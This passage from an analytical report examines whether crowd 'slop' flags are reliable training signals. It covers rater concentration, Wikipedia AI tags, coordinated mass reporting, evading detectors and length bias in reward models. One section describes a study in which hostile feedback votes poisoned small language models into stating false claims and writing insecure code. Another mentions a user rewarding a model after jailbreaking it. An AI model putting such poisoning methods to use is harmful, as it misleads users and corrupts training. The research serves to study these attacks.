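*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million raters and found that a fifth of the raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. The most active raters were also the most politically polarized, and they kept returning to notes on posts from the same accounts. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found ratings similarly concentrated, with the top 1% of raters giving 23% of ratings and the top 10% giving 61.5%.

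The researchers then removed the ten most active raters and ran X's published algorithm again. Of 152,565 public notes, 4,587 no longer qualified. Removing any batch of ratings that large might change some results, and the researchers didn't test a random batch of the same size for comparison. Still, ten people out of 1.3 million appear to have affected 3% of the public notes, even though X's system, unlike a simple count of slop flags, is designed to require agreement between opposing groups.

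### Wikipedia's AI tags

The most detailed record of people labeling suspected AI text comes from English Wikipedia. Editors who suspect that a page contains such text can tag it with a banner saying so, and can also give a reason. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collected every use of this tag from October 2024 to September 2026 and found 11,882, about half of them with a stated reason.

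The tags came from 797 editors, but three of them placed 70% of the 10,978 tags that the researchers could trace to a person. The other 794 placed an average of about four each. A classifier trained on all the tags equally would mostly learn to imitate those three editors.

These tags are about whether a model wrote the text. English Wikipedia has banned AI-generated article text, with a few exceptions, since March 2026, so editors have reason to tag even a well-written page if they think a model wrote it. Morgenstern and colleagues studied the reasons editors gave but didn't check whether the tags were correct.

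For comparison, the researchers asked high school students and undergraduates in Vermont what makes writing seem AI-generated. They collected 74 surveys from at least 44 students, some of whom answered both before and after a workshop. The sample is small, and they don't claim it represents students in general.

In more than 90% of the survey responses, students were confident that they could tell, at least sometimes, when AI had written something. But their clues contradicted one another. Some thought AI writing was flowery and full of long sentences, while others called it plain and choppy. Some looked for grammatical mistakes, and others for a lack of them. One student listed both extremely formal grammar and frequent grammatical errors as signs of AI writing.

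Both groups relied on more than the text. Students mentioned authors who didn't seem to care about the conversation, or described writing as "soulless" and "AI-y". Editors cited an author's past behavior, results from detection software, and pages where other editors had collected signs of AI.

### Neutrality and enthusiasm

The students agreed most that neutrality was a sign of AI, which they associated with unemotional writing that doesn't take sides. Wikipedia editors looked for the opposite, including a "promotional tone", writing that was "too enthusiastic", and undue emphasis on a subject's importance.

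Morgenstern and colleagues explain the difference with *pragmatic infelicity*, a linguistics term for language that is well formed but doesn't suit the occasion. Friends expect one another to have opinions, while an encyclopedia is supposed to keep its authors' opinions out. People in both settings may suspect AI when a text breaks the local rule. The frequent use of words like "too" and "overly" supports this. One student, for example, objected to formal structure because the conversation was informal.

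Alternatively, AI models may actually write differently in the two settings. A chatbot may give a carefully balanced answer to a question about a quarrel but write a gushing article about a small company. The students and the editors could both be right about the AI text they usually see. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was correct because they didn't know which texts were AI-generated. Either way, a feature that marks slop in one setting may be normal, or even desirable, in another.

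Students read an exchange about whether it is ever acceptable to end contact with someone without explanation. One person gave a balanced reply, and the other answered, "this feels very chatgpt". Several students attributed this accusation to dashes or sentence structure, but others thought the accuser wanted to dismiss an inconvenient argument. A developer would learn nothing about slop from a flag sent for that purpose.

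### From reasons to links

Over 2026, Wikipedia editors gave shorter reasons and referred less often to the text itself.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tags with a written reason of at least four words | 63–78% (January–February) | 20–26% (August–September) |
| Grounds given per written reason (median) | 5 (January) | 2 (August) |
| Reasons that cite a feature of the text | about 80% (December 2025) | under 20% (September) |
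| Reasons that cite a noticeboard | under 25% (every month through June) | 53–70% (every month from July) |

The noticeboard is a page where volunteers who clean up AI text coordinate their work. The researchers counted 1,801 reasons that named it, and 1,475 of those contained only the link. Such a link shows other editors that someone has already raised the matter, but it doesn't identify any fault in the writing.

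Editors may have given short reasons because the evidence was already in the noticeboard discussion, not because they had become careless. More than a fifth of all stated reasons cited a pattern of AI use by a particular user, which suggests that editors sometimes investigate one author and then tag many of that author's pages. The tags could well be right about who or what wrote the pages. But if one investigation leads to 40 tags, a developer has one judgment about an author and may not have 40 separate judgments of text.

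The new habits started with the three busiest taggers, and other editors took them up about two months later. The busiest editor's share of monthly tags fell from 53% in June to 25% in September, while the number of people placing tags rose from 128 to 163, so the change wasn't simply a result of those three placing more of the tags. Even without the top three, reasons consisting only of a link made up 47% of the total in September.

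Editors also influence one another through a guide called "Signs of AI writing". At least 66 people who placed tags had also edited it. They can notice a feature while tagging and add it to the guide, where others will learn to look for it.

Morgenstern and colleagues measured the guide's effect on wording with Heaps' law, a formula for how vocabulary grows as a body of text gets longer:

V = K · N^β

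V is the number of distinct words, N is the total number of words, and K and β are constants fitted to the text. A lower β means that new words appear more slowly. β was 0.44 for reasons that cited the guide and 0.60 for the others. Doubling the text would therefore increase the number of distinct words by about 36% in the first group and 52% in the second.

But the guide hasn't produced a fixed list of signs. The researchers identified 467 kinds of evidence in the editors' reasons, and 212 of them appeared only once. Those 212 made up only about 1% of all the evidence cited, so most reasons drew on a much smaller common set.

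Because of these changes, the date of a tag matters to a developer. The reasons given in January could teach a model which phrases editors objected to, but many of those given in September would teach it only that a page was connected to a noticeboard case. Standards can also shift while the stated reasons stay the same, as on r/RealOrAI, where members became more likely over a year to call real images and videos AI.

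### What copying does to an average

Combining many judgments helps because different people make different mistakes. Suppose nine editors each have a 70% chance of judging a page correctly. If they judge it independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If eight of them copy the first, the group will be right only 70% of the time, even though the editors always agree.

In practice, people may copy only some of the time or learn the same mistaken rule. The Spearman-Brown formula can be extended to cover these shared errors. Let *r* be the reliability of one rater, *k* the number of raters and ρ the correlation between two raters' errors. The reliability of their average is

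R = r / (r + (1 − r) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

For 50 raters with *r* = 0.05 and no shared errors, the formula gives 0.72, as before. If ρ is 0.1, reliability falls to 0.31, and adding more raters can't raise it above 0.34.

A developer who checked only how much the raters agreed would think the labels had improved, although their actual reliability had fallen by more than half. Shared errors increase agreement, so the correlation between two raters' verdicts would rise from 0.05 to 0.145. With that correlation, the standard Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.89 for 50 raters.

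Platforms can encourage this kind of conformity without meaning to. Since 2022, Community Notes has scored raters partly on whether their ratings match a note's eventual status, and new members need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this may lead people to rate as they expect the majority to. A site that gave more weight to slop flaggers who agreed with everyone else would create a similar incentive. Hiding other people's flags until a reader has voted would prevent direct copying, but 50 readers who had all learned from one article that dashes are a sign of AI could still make the same mistake.

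### Whether a model should learn local norms

A reward model trained on the Wikipedia tags would probably learn to give enthusiastic writing a low score. Less enthusiasm would often improve an encyclopedia article. But if a developer used the same reward model to train a general chatbot, the chatbot's birthday messages might become as flat as the writing that the Vermont students called soulless.

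Combining flags from several communities may not solve the problem. For example, 30% of students might flag a neutral reply and 5% an enthusiastic one, with the figures reversed for editors. With equal numbers of students and editors, both replies have a flag rate of 17.5%, and the model learns nothing about tone. If 90% of readers are editors, the rates are 7.5% for the neutral reply and 27.5% for the enthusiastic one. The model then learns the editors' preference and applies it to students as well.

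Wikipedia's guide already affects writing elsewhere. Humanizer, a popular add-on for AI agents, uses the guide as a list of patterns to remove from text. Some of those patterns are faults mainly because they don't belong in an encyclopedia.

The best argument for community flags is that models should perhaps learn local norms. A single standard of good writing may not suit both an encyclopedia and a conversation between friends. A model that drafts reference articles should avoid what experienced editors dislike, even if students have other tastes. Reward models can accommodate such differences because they score an answer together with its prompt, so the same cheerful sentence can score high in a birthday message and low in an article about a company.

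This defense works if the developer records where each flag came from and uses that flag to train writing for a similar purpose. It helps less with a general chatbot, which has to write many kinds of text that no community flags.

Shared guides may also make raters more consistent, as a marking scheme does for teachers. Editors who read a page themselves and then apply the same guide still make their own judgments, unlike editors who copy a verdict. Editors who cite the guide describe pages with a narrower vocabulary, but this doesn't show that they would tag the same pages. The copy-editors in the slop study by Shaib and colleagues also shared a guide, and they still hardly agreed.

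Researchers could test how a guide affects editors' judgments by asking editors to judge pages of known origin. They would give the guide to only half the editors and hide any earlier discussion of the pages from everyone. If the editors with the guide agreed more often but were no more accurate, they would be learning shared mistakes from it as well as shared standards.

Three people placed most of the Wikipedia tags. That may not be a problem, since they probably have far more practice than the average reader, and developers often prefer a small team of experts to a crowd. But in the study by Russell and colleagues, a majority vote corrected the mistakes of individual experts, and the Wikipedia tags can rarely be checked this way. The 11,882 tags are spread over 11,780 pages, so hardly any page has a second tag.

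## Coordinated flagging and disguised AI text

People can manipulate slop flags in two ways. They can flag a good post to hurt its author, or they can disguise an empty AI-written post so that readers don't flag it. The proposal's fifth premise fails if either tactic can shift the flags very far. Experience with similar systems suggests that small groups often can, and that every defence either takes a lot of resources or misses some manipulation.

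### Mass reporting on social networks

Facebook's owner, Meta, has removed several networks of people who filed false reports together, a practice it calls mass reporting. One network in Vietnam submitted hundreds or even thousands of complaints against activists and other government critics, according to *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021). The network relied mostly on real and duplicate accounts, so blocking fake accounts wouldn't have been enough to stop it. Earlier in 2021, Meta removed a separate Vietnamese group called E47, whose members reported posts they disliked, as Pearson wrote for Reuters.

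These networks vary in size. In Indonesia, about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages worked together to falsely report people for hate speech, terrorism and other violations, according to a Meta statement quoted in Social Media Today. Meta (2022) removed a Russian network that repeatedly filed false reports against people in Ukraine and Russia. It had about 200 accounts and coordinated mainly through a cooking-themed Facebook group with about 50 members, according to *Facebook-owner Meta says it is considering steps to curb Russian government misinformation*.

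These campaigns all abused reports of rule violations, which can get someone removed from a site. A slop flag does less damage and may attract fewer organized attackers. But it is harder to refute, because even professional editors hardly agree on what is slop, whereas a moderator can check whether an account impersonates someone.

Most people who report content may still be sincere. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that on Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked abuse reports, users who filed more reports also had more of them upheld. It concluded that users in general weren't exploiting the system. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same correlation would appear if half of every user's reports were invalid, and a few organized groups would barely affect it.

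The closest known case to a hostile slop flag comes from Archive of Our Own (AO3), a fan-fiction site. Fanlore's *AO3 Comment Bots* reports that bots there have posted comments accusing writers of using AI. AO3 describes other bot comments, such as claims about invented data breaches, as false accusations meant to alarm or harass users. A bot that can post such comments could probably submit flags too.

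Nobody appears to have documented an organized campaign through LinkedIn's slop button since its launch in July 2026, though people have warned of one. Waldemar Ingdahl of the Institute for Futures Studies told LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, that the hard part would be maintaining trust that flags reflect quality and not disagreement or coordinated reporting (O'Sullivan, 2026, *What happens if your LinkedIn post gets tagged as AI slop*). The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, because an attack would be hard to see from outside. LinkedIn's private notice to a flagged author would look the same whether the flaggers were sincere or organized.

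### How 50 people can outweigh 10,000

Suppose a site limits the reach of any post that gets 40 flags, and two posts each have 10,000 ordinary readers. The first post is padded, and 30% of its readers think it is slop, but only one in 100 of those reports it, so it gets 30 flags. The second post is good, and only 5% of its readers think it is slop. At the same reporting rate, they give it five flags, but 50 people who dislike the author also flag it, so it gets 55 flags and the site limits its reach.

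The site then limits the good post and leaves the padded one alone. Each member of the group counts as much as 100 ordinary readers who judged a post to be slop, and the 9,500 readers who had no complaint about the good post don't count at all. Using flag rates doesn't help, since the good post's rate is about 0.55% and the padded one's is 0.30%.

Raising the threshold to 60 would stop this group, but not a slightly larger one. It would also let more slop through, because a post as padded as the first would need 20,000 readers to reach the threshold instead of about 13,300. A "not slop" button would let satisfied readers vote for a post. If one in 100 of them used it, the good post would get 95 votes. But the author of the padded post could also ask 50 friends to vote for it.

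Coordinated flagging can do harm that continues after LinkedIn discovers the attack and restores the post's reach, because LinkedIn also uses reports to tune its classifiers. By then, the classifiers might already have learned to mark down other posts on the same subject or in the same style.

### Votes that change what a model says

Hostile feedback can also affect a model that generates text. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), attackers could write prompts and vote on the model's answers but couldn't write the answers. The researchers mixed the attackers' votes with ordinary feedback, trained small open models on the mixture, and tested whether the models had learned false claims.

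In one experiment, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were hostile and promoted a false claim about an invented animal called a "wag". Before training, the model chose the false claim over a correct statement 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test wouldn't have alerted a developer.

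A few hostile votes can influence a model even when ordinary votes far outnumber them. When the researchers combined 100 hostile examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model picked a false piece of financial news 73% of the time, up from 34% without any hostile examples. They suggest that hostile votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

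The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were adversarial, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions after the standard attack.

The training method also mattered. The results above come from a method that learns from separate votes on single answers. With a method that learns from preference pairs, the figures for the false claim were 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. The 11% is far below the 51% above, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable. The gap is worrying for slop flags, which are also votes on single texts.

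Slop flags differ from these votes in ways that should limit the damage. A slop button only lets people mark a text down, so it would be poorly suited to teaching a model a particular falsehood, though it might teach the model to avoid a style or subject. Honest flags might also do more to offset the attackers' flags, since many would concern the same styles. Nobody appears to have tested either point. The models in the study were also small, and the researchers couldn't test commercial developers' safeguards.

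Users can give harmful feedback without trying to change a model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user gave positive feedback after getting a model to break its safety rules. A developer who treated all positive feedback as a sign of quality would train the model to break those rules more often.

### Empty posts without the usual signs

An author can avoid flags by removing the features that readers associate with AI, even if the content stays as empty as before. TechRadar reports that LinkedIn has publicly named some of the signs it targets, so authors can easily find out what to remove. O'Sullivan's article includes a checklist for avoiding the slop button, with warnings against em dashes, neat bulleted lists and openers like "in today's fast-paced world".

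Some of this advice does improve writing. Readers lose nothing when an author deletes a stock opener, and the checklist also tells authors to write in their own voice first and use AI only for editing. But replacing dashes with commas doesn't add substance to an empty post.

In the study by Russell and colleagues, one expert failed to detect any of the articles that a model had written with instructions to hide the signs of AI, although the majority vote of the five experts still caught nearly all of them. A crowd of ordinary readers couldn't be expected to do as well.

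People who write their own posts may also change their style. TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* quotes Srinivasan as saying he was "increasingly conscious on how to not sound like AI". If many people drop a stylistic feature to avoid sounding like AI, flags based on it become less informative. The flags can even become misleading if people who write empty posts drop the feature faster than everyone else.

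Suppose 400 of 1,000 posts are empty, and 60% of the empty posts and 10% of the good ones contain em dashes. Readers who flag every post with a dash will flag 240 empty posts and 60 good ones, so 80% of their flags are right. Then a popular article names dashes as a sign of AI. People who write empty posts remove the dashes until only 5% of those posts have any, while other writers change nothing. The same readers now flag 20 empty posts and 60 good ones. Only 25% of their flags are right, which is worse than the 40% they would get by flagging posts at random.

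Platforms can make disguise harder by looking at behaviour as well as wording. According to Entrepreneur, LinkedIn's comment classifiers also consider how many comments an account posts and in what pattern, since people who use automated tools may comment much faster and more often than others. Rewording the comments doesn't hide that pattern. But the method may also catch people who comment a lot without such tools, and it will miss someone who posts one empty AI essay a week.

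LinkedIn updated its comment classifiers in November, and Srinivasan said views of slop comments had fallen more than 20% in testing (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*). If LinkedIn counts slop comments with its own classifiers, the figure leaves out any comment disguised well enough to get past them.

### Reviewing and limiting reports

Human review is the most direct defence against hostile flags, because a flag then has no effect until someone has looked at the text. Kagi already reviews every slop report. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, 20 survey respondents wanted platforms to prevent abuse of flagging and suggested verifying that each flag came from a person and didn't serve a political agenda.

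Human review would take much more labor at LinkedIn. If its members sent a million reports in two weeks and each took a minute to review, reviewing them would occupy about 208 people full-time. A minute is also very little time to judge slop, since professional editors disagreed even after reading far more carefully. LinkedIn could save work by reviewing only the posts that are about to lose reach. It decides some reports of rule violations automatically and sends others to human reviewers, according to its report to California for the second half of 2024. It hasn't said whether anyone reviews slop reports.

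Rate limits, which cap how often an account can act, take less work. AO3 lowered its limit on comments, especially for guests, and added new filters. A scam comment now has a one in 100 chance of getting through, according to a statement quoted in Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025). Rate limits work well against a bot that posts thousands of comments, but not against 50 people who each flag a post once. A strict limit would also block flags from the most diligent honest users. On Wikipedia, where three editors placed 70% of the AI tags, it could remove most of the data.

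A platform can also give more weight to people whose past flags were accurate, but first it has to decide which flags were accurate. If it goes by the majority, a large enough hostile group can get its own flags counted as accurate.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulates this problem using the public algorithm of X's fact-checking system, which removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions. This worked when bad raters were rare, but failed once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating. At that point the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. In a system with 1.3 million raters, 12% would be 156,000 people, which would be hard to organize. On a small forum, a few dozen people could reach that share.

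### Requiring agreement between opponents

Community Notes has a cleverer defence against groups, which is to discount support that comes from only one side. Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the algorithm models each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the overall average rating, i_u is the rater's general leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The last term, f_u × f_n, represents viewpoint. The algorithm places each rater (f_u) and each note (f_n) on a scale using only the pattern of who rated what. When a rater and a note are on the same side of the scale, the product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. A note generally needs an i_n above 0.40 to appear in public (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*).

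For example, suppose μ is 0.2, every rater is equally lenient (i_u = 0), and raters are at either +1 or −1 on the scale. Note A gets 80 "helpful" ratings from one side and 20 "not helpful" ratings from the other. The formula fits these ratings exactly if i_n is 0.3 and f_n is 0.5:

- raters at +1: 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1
- raters at −1: 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0

Note B gets 50 ratings from each side, and 70% of each side calls it helpful. The best fit is then an i_n of 0.5 and an f_n of 0. Note B passes the threshold and Note A doesn't, even though 80% of raters liked A and only 70% liked B. (The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero, which this example ignores.)

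A site could treat slop flags the same way, so that 50 flags from people who always flag together would count mostly as evidence of their shared viewpoint. But it would need to know which readers thought a post was fine, and LinkedIn's button records only complaints. It would also need many ratings from each person to place them on the scale, and most people rarely flag anything. The method also wouldn't remove a prejudice that both sides share, such as a distrust of posts full of em dashes.

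Requiring agreement also discards most of the data. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. In their main simulations, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes even when all raters were honest. The delay is a serious problem for fact-checking, because a false post may spread before the note appears. A developer collecting training data can wait a day, and could do without nine flags in ten if the rest were good. But the remaining flags would come mainly from popular posts, and a flag on a chatbot answer that only one person read would never qualify.

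Organized groups can still manipulate the system. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated groups of 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes they targeted from appearing. Selvam and colleagues used real data to test the opposite attack, in which accounts that appear to hold opposing views all support the same note. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of them over the threshold.

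That figure applies only to the core algorithm. X has other defences, such as detecting groups of accounts that rate together, and Selvam and colleagues say they have added protection against this attack. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but have an interest in its reputation. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally worked out what this kind of algorithm guarantees, so researchers have to find its weaknesses by testing. X has also tightened its rating thresholds, and since late 2025 it has used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

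### Secret thresholds and LinkedIn's safeguards

Publishing a system's rules makes it easier both to attack and to repair. X releases its code and, after a 48-hour delay, its ratings, so an attacker could study the algorithm as Selvam and colleagues did. Kagi publishes its 80% threshold for moving websites down its results, so the owner of a site where 75% of the pages are AI-generated knows the site will probably not be moved down.

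According to TechSpot, LinkedIn hasn't explained how its classifiers work or how it decides that a post is slop. The lack of explanation makes it harder for a group to know how many flags it needs, but the group can send as many as possible. It also means that honest authors can't tell how close they are to losing readers, and researchers can't check whether the safeguards work.

Srinivasan has described the safeguards only in general terms. He said that "no single piece of feedback" determines how far a post spreads, and that LinkedIn has built protections against members using individual feedback to target others unfairly. This suggests that one hostile member can't suppress a post alone, but it doesn't explain what happens when 50 people flag the same post, whether LinkedIn checks if they are connected, or whether it removes hostile flags before using reports to tune its classifiers.

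LinkedIn's representatives have also given different impressions of what a flag does. According to O'Sullivan, a spokesperson said that flagged posts get less reach, much as they do when someone chooses "not interested". Social Media Today reports that a post loses reach only if many members report it. Even a small group might do some harm under the first description, but under the second it would need enough members to meet a threshold that LinkedIn hasn't disclosed.

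## Why preference training rewards padding

Models trained on people's choices between answers tend to become wordy because raters pick the longer answer a little too often. Slop flags could help correct this, since padding is one of the main faults that readers call slop, but only if flags carry information that preference pairs lack, which is the proposal's sixth premise. It is also unclear why people seem to reward long answers when they compare them but complain about padding when they flag.

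### How a slight preference grows

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer won in three sets of preference pairs. It won 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% of those from the Stack Exchange question sites, where the winner was the answer with more upvotes. It won 63.1% of the pairs in an artificial set, for which a language model wrote one answer meant to be good and one meant to be bad for each prompt.

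In the WebGPT comparisons, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time. But the reward model trained on those comparisons tended to score longer answers higher, with an average correlation of 0.72 between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt.

The reward model gave length too much weight because length is easy to detect. Raters choose answers for many reasons that are hard for a small model to detect, and on most pairs the reward model never became confident about the winner. On the pairs where it did, the longer answer had usually won. Nearly all its confident mistakes were high scores for longer answers that raters had rejected. When the researchers removed WebGPT pairs until long and short answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little apart from length.

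Training the policy enlarges the preference again. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7% chance of winning corresponds to a score lead of 0.23. If two versions of an answer differ only in length, the longer one has that lead every time, even though 44% of raters would have chosen the shorter one. The brake on training limits the effect but doesn't remove it. In theory, a fully trained policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring version by

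exp(score lead / β)

where β is the strength of the brake. Singhal and colleagues normally set β to 0.04, which makes the multiplier about 300. A model that began by writing the long and short versions equally often would end up writing the long one more than 99% of the time. With a brake three times as strong, it would still do so about 87% of the time. Real training stops short of this limit, but it moves in the same direction.

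In the WebGPT experiment, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training and found that only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. That share was 53% for Stack Exchange and 27% for the artificial pairs.

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" describes a policy trained with a reward based only on length. On WebGPT questions, language models acting as raters preferred this policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained with a learned reward model. The raters may have favored longer answers themselves, which would have raised both percentages.

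### Pairs that differ in one feature

Longer answers often contain more information, so ordinary preference pairs can't show whether a reward model favors the extra content or just the extra words. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this by rewriting answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature.

To test length, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a real question from a chatbot site, then told it to make the answer longer and change nothing else, and finally to shorten the long version. They compared the long version with the shortened one instead of the original so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user.

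Three people judged each pair of answers. For most features, the judges were paid online workers in the United States and Britain, who chose an answer or declared a tie and explained their choice. Judging the vagueness pairs required knowledge of language-processing research, so three of the researchers did it. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs, scored the same answers.

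| Feature that the rewrite added | How often reward models scored that version higher | How often people preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often as the models |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often than the models |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models favored the lengthened answer in three out of five pairs, while people favored it in only one out of three. The human figure comes from the 89 length pairs that produced a majority, so the true rate is plausibly between 24% and 44%, and very likely below half. Individual votes were noisy. The published agreement score implies that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of those pairs, little more than random voting would produce.

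Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the difference between two answers in each feature correlated with which one was preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 for people's. Adding these features therefore tended to raise an answer's score from the reward model while making people slightly less likely to choose it.

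Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data to look for the source of the problem. When only one answer had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers argue that reward models learn such imbalances and exaggerate them.

For structure, much of the increase from 65.5% to 89.5% arises because the 89.5% counts how often the structured answer scored higher, by any margin. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% preference perfectly would score structured answers modestly higher, so it would rank them first in every pair that differed only in structure. Majority votes among people have a similar but weaker effect. If each of three raters has a 65.5% chance of choosing the structured answer, it will win the vote about 72% of the time. People's preference for the structured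 rewrites was also about as strong as the reward models' preference. The 89.5% is therefore weak evidence that the reward models were wrong about people's tastes, but it does show how a moderate preference for lists could lead a policy to use them almost everywhere.

This arithmetic can't explain the result for length, because people and reward models leaned in opposite directions. A simple imbalance in the training data doesn't seem to explain it either. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training data as in the rewritten pairs. The reward models may have learned to associate length with thoroughness, then scored padded answers as if they were thorough.

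The researchers tried to correct the bias by training the reward models on 1,000 more pairs in which a lengthened answer lost. The share of pairs in which the models scored the longer version higher then fell by about 15 percentage points. But the models' disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only about three points, well within the margin of error. The extra training reduced the bias toward length but did not clearly improve the models' ability to identify which long answers people disliked.

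### Newer reward models and AI judges

Some newer reward models penalize length instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be verbose and still correct. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. A good reward model should score both correct answers above the wrong one.

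The oldest model did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but usually chose correctly when the correct answer was the verbose one. Several newer models were more likely to favor the wrong answer when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, and these differ widely in how much they favor padding. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The right verdict was a tie. The share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude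 Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the true values for the last two could both be zero. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one, and every judge, including the two that didn't favor padding, chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Formatting influenced these judges more than length did. On 30 pairs with the same content, two human annotators preferred the version with headings, lists and other formatting 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

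The preference for length also appears when AI judges assess answers that people wrote for each other. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, largely from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In a test sample, GPT-4o disagreed with people 419 times, choosing the longer answer in 248 of those cases and the shorter one in 171. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar imbalance, 248 to 184, while Llama 4's split of 232 to 199 could be due to chance.

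All of Soumik's judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may behave differently. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a given reward model or judge favors long answers. If a reward model is already biased against long answers, adding a penalty for padding would make that bias worse.

### Comparing models at equal length

If a judge likes long answers, a developer can improve a model's test results just by making it wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed this effect on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-4. The baseline model beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

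Their solution estimates what the result would have been if both models' answers had been the same length. It fits a formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic(a + φ · tanh(d / σ) + c)

Here logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the formula, *a* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *d* is how much longer its answer is, and σ is the typical size of such differences. φ measures how much the judge rewards length, and *c* allows for some prompts suiting one model better than the other. The tanh function levels off, so going from 100 to 300 extra words matters less than going from none to 200. After fitting the formula, the researchers set *d* to zero and recalculate the win rate.

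For example, suppose *a* is 0.03, φ is 0.5 and *c* is zero, and the model's answers are longer than the baseline's by σ. Length then contributes 0.5 × tanh(1), or 0.38, and the model wins 60% of the time. Without the length term it wins 51% of the time, so nearly all of its apparent advantage came from its longer answers.

With this correction, the wordy version of GPT-4 won 51.6% of its comparisons and the concise version won 41.9%. AlpacaEval's ranking of models also came closer to the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

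Length control can also remove credit that a model deserves. If one model writes more because it answers a part of the question that another ignores, some of its advantage will look like an effect of length. *AdapAlpaca*, a variant of the test described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), instead compares answers with reference answers of similar length. The research behind it attributes long answers' higher win rates mainly to the extra information they contain. Matching lengths makes the comparison fairer, but developers still can't use it to determine how long an answer should be.

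### Why people might reward length and complain about padding

People often seem to like longer answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings from 1,396 people who had put their own prompts to several chatbots at once and scored each answer out of 100. Among answers to the same prompt, length was more strongly associated with the score than any other feature measured. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. Flaggers and copy-editors, however, object to padding. There are at least four possible reasons for the difference.

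Raters paid per task may hurry and pick the answer that looks more thorough at a glance. But in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, paid workers tended to reject the lengthened answers, even though their tasks were only three or four minutes long. Having to justify their choices may have made them more careful.

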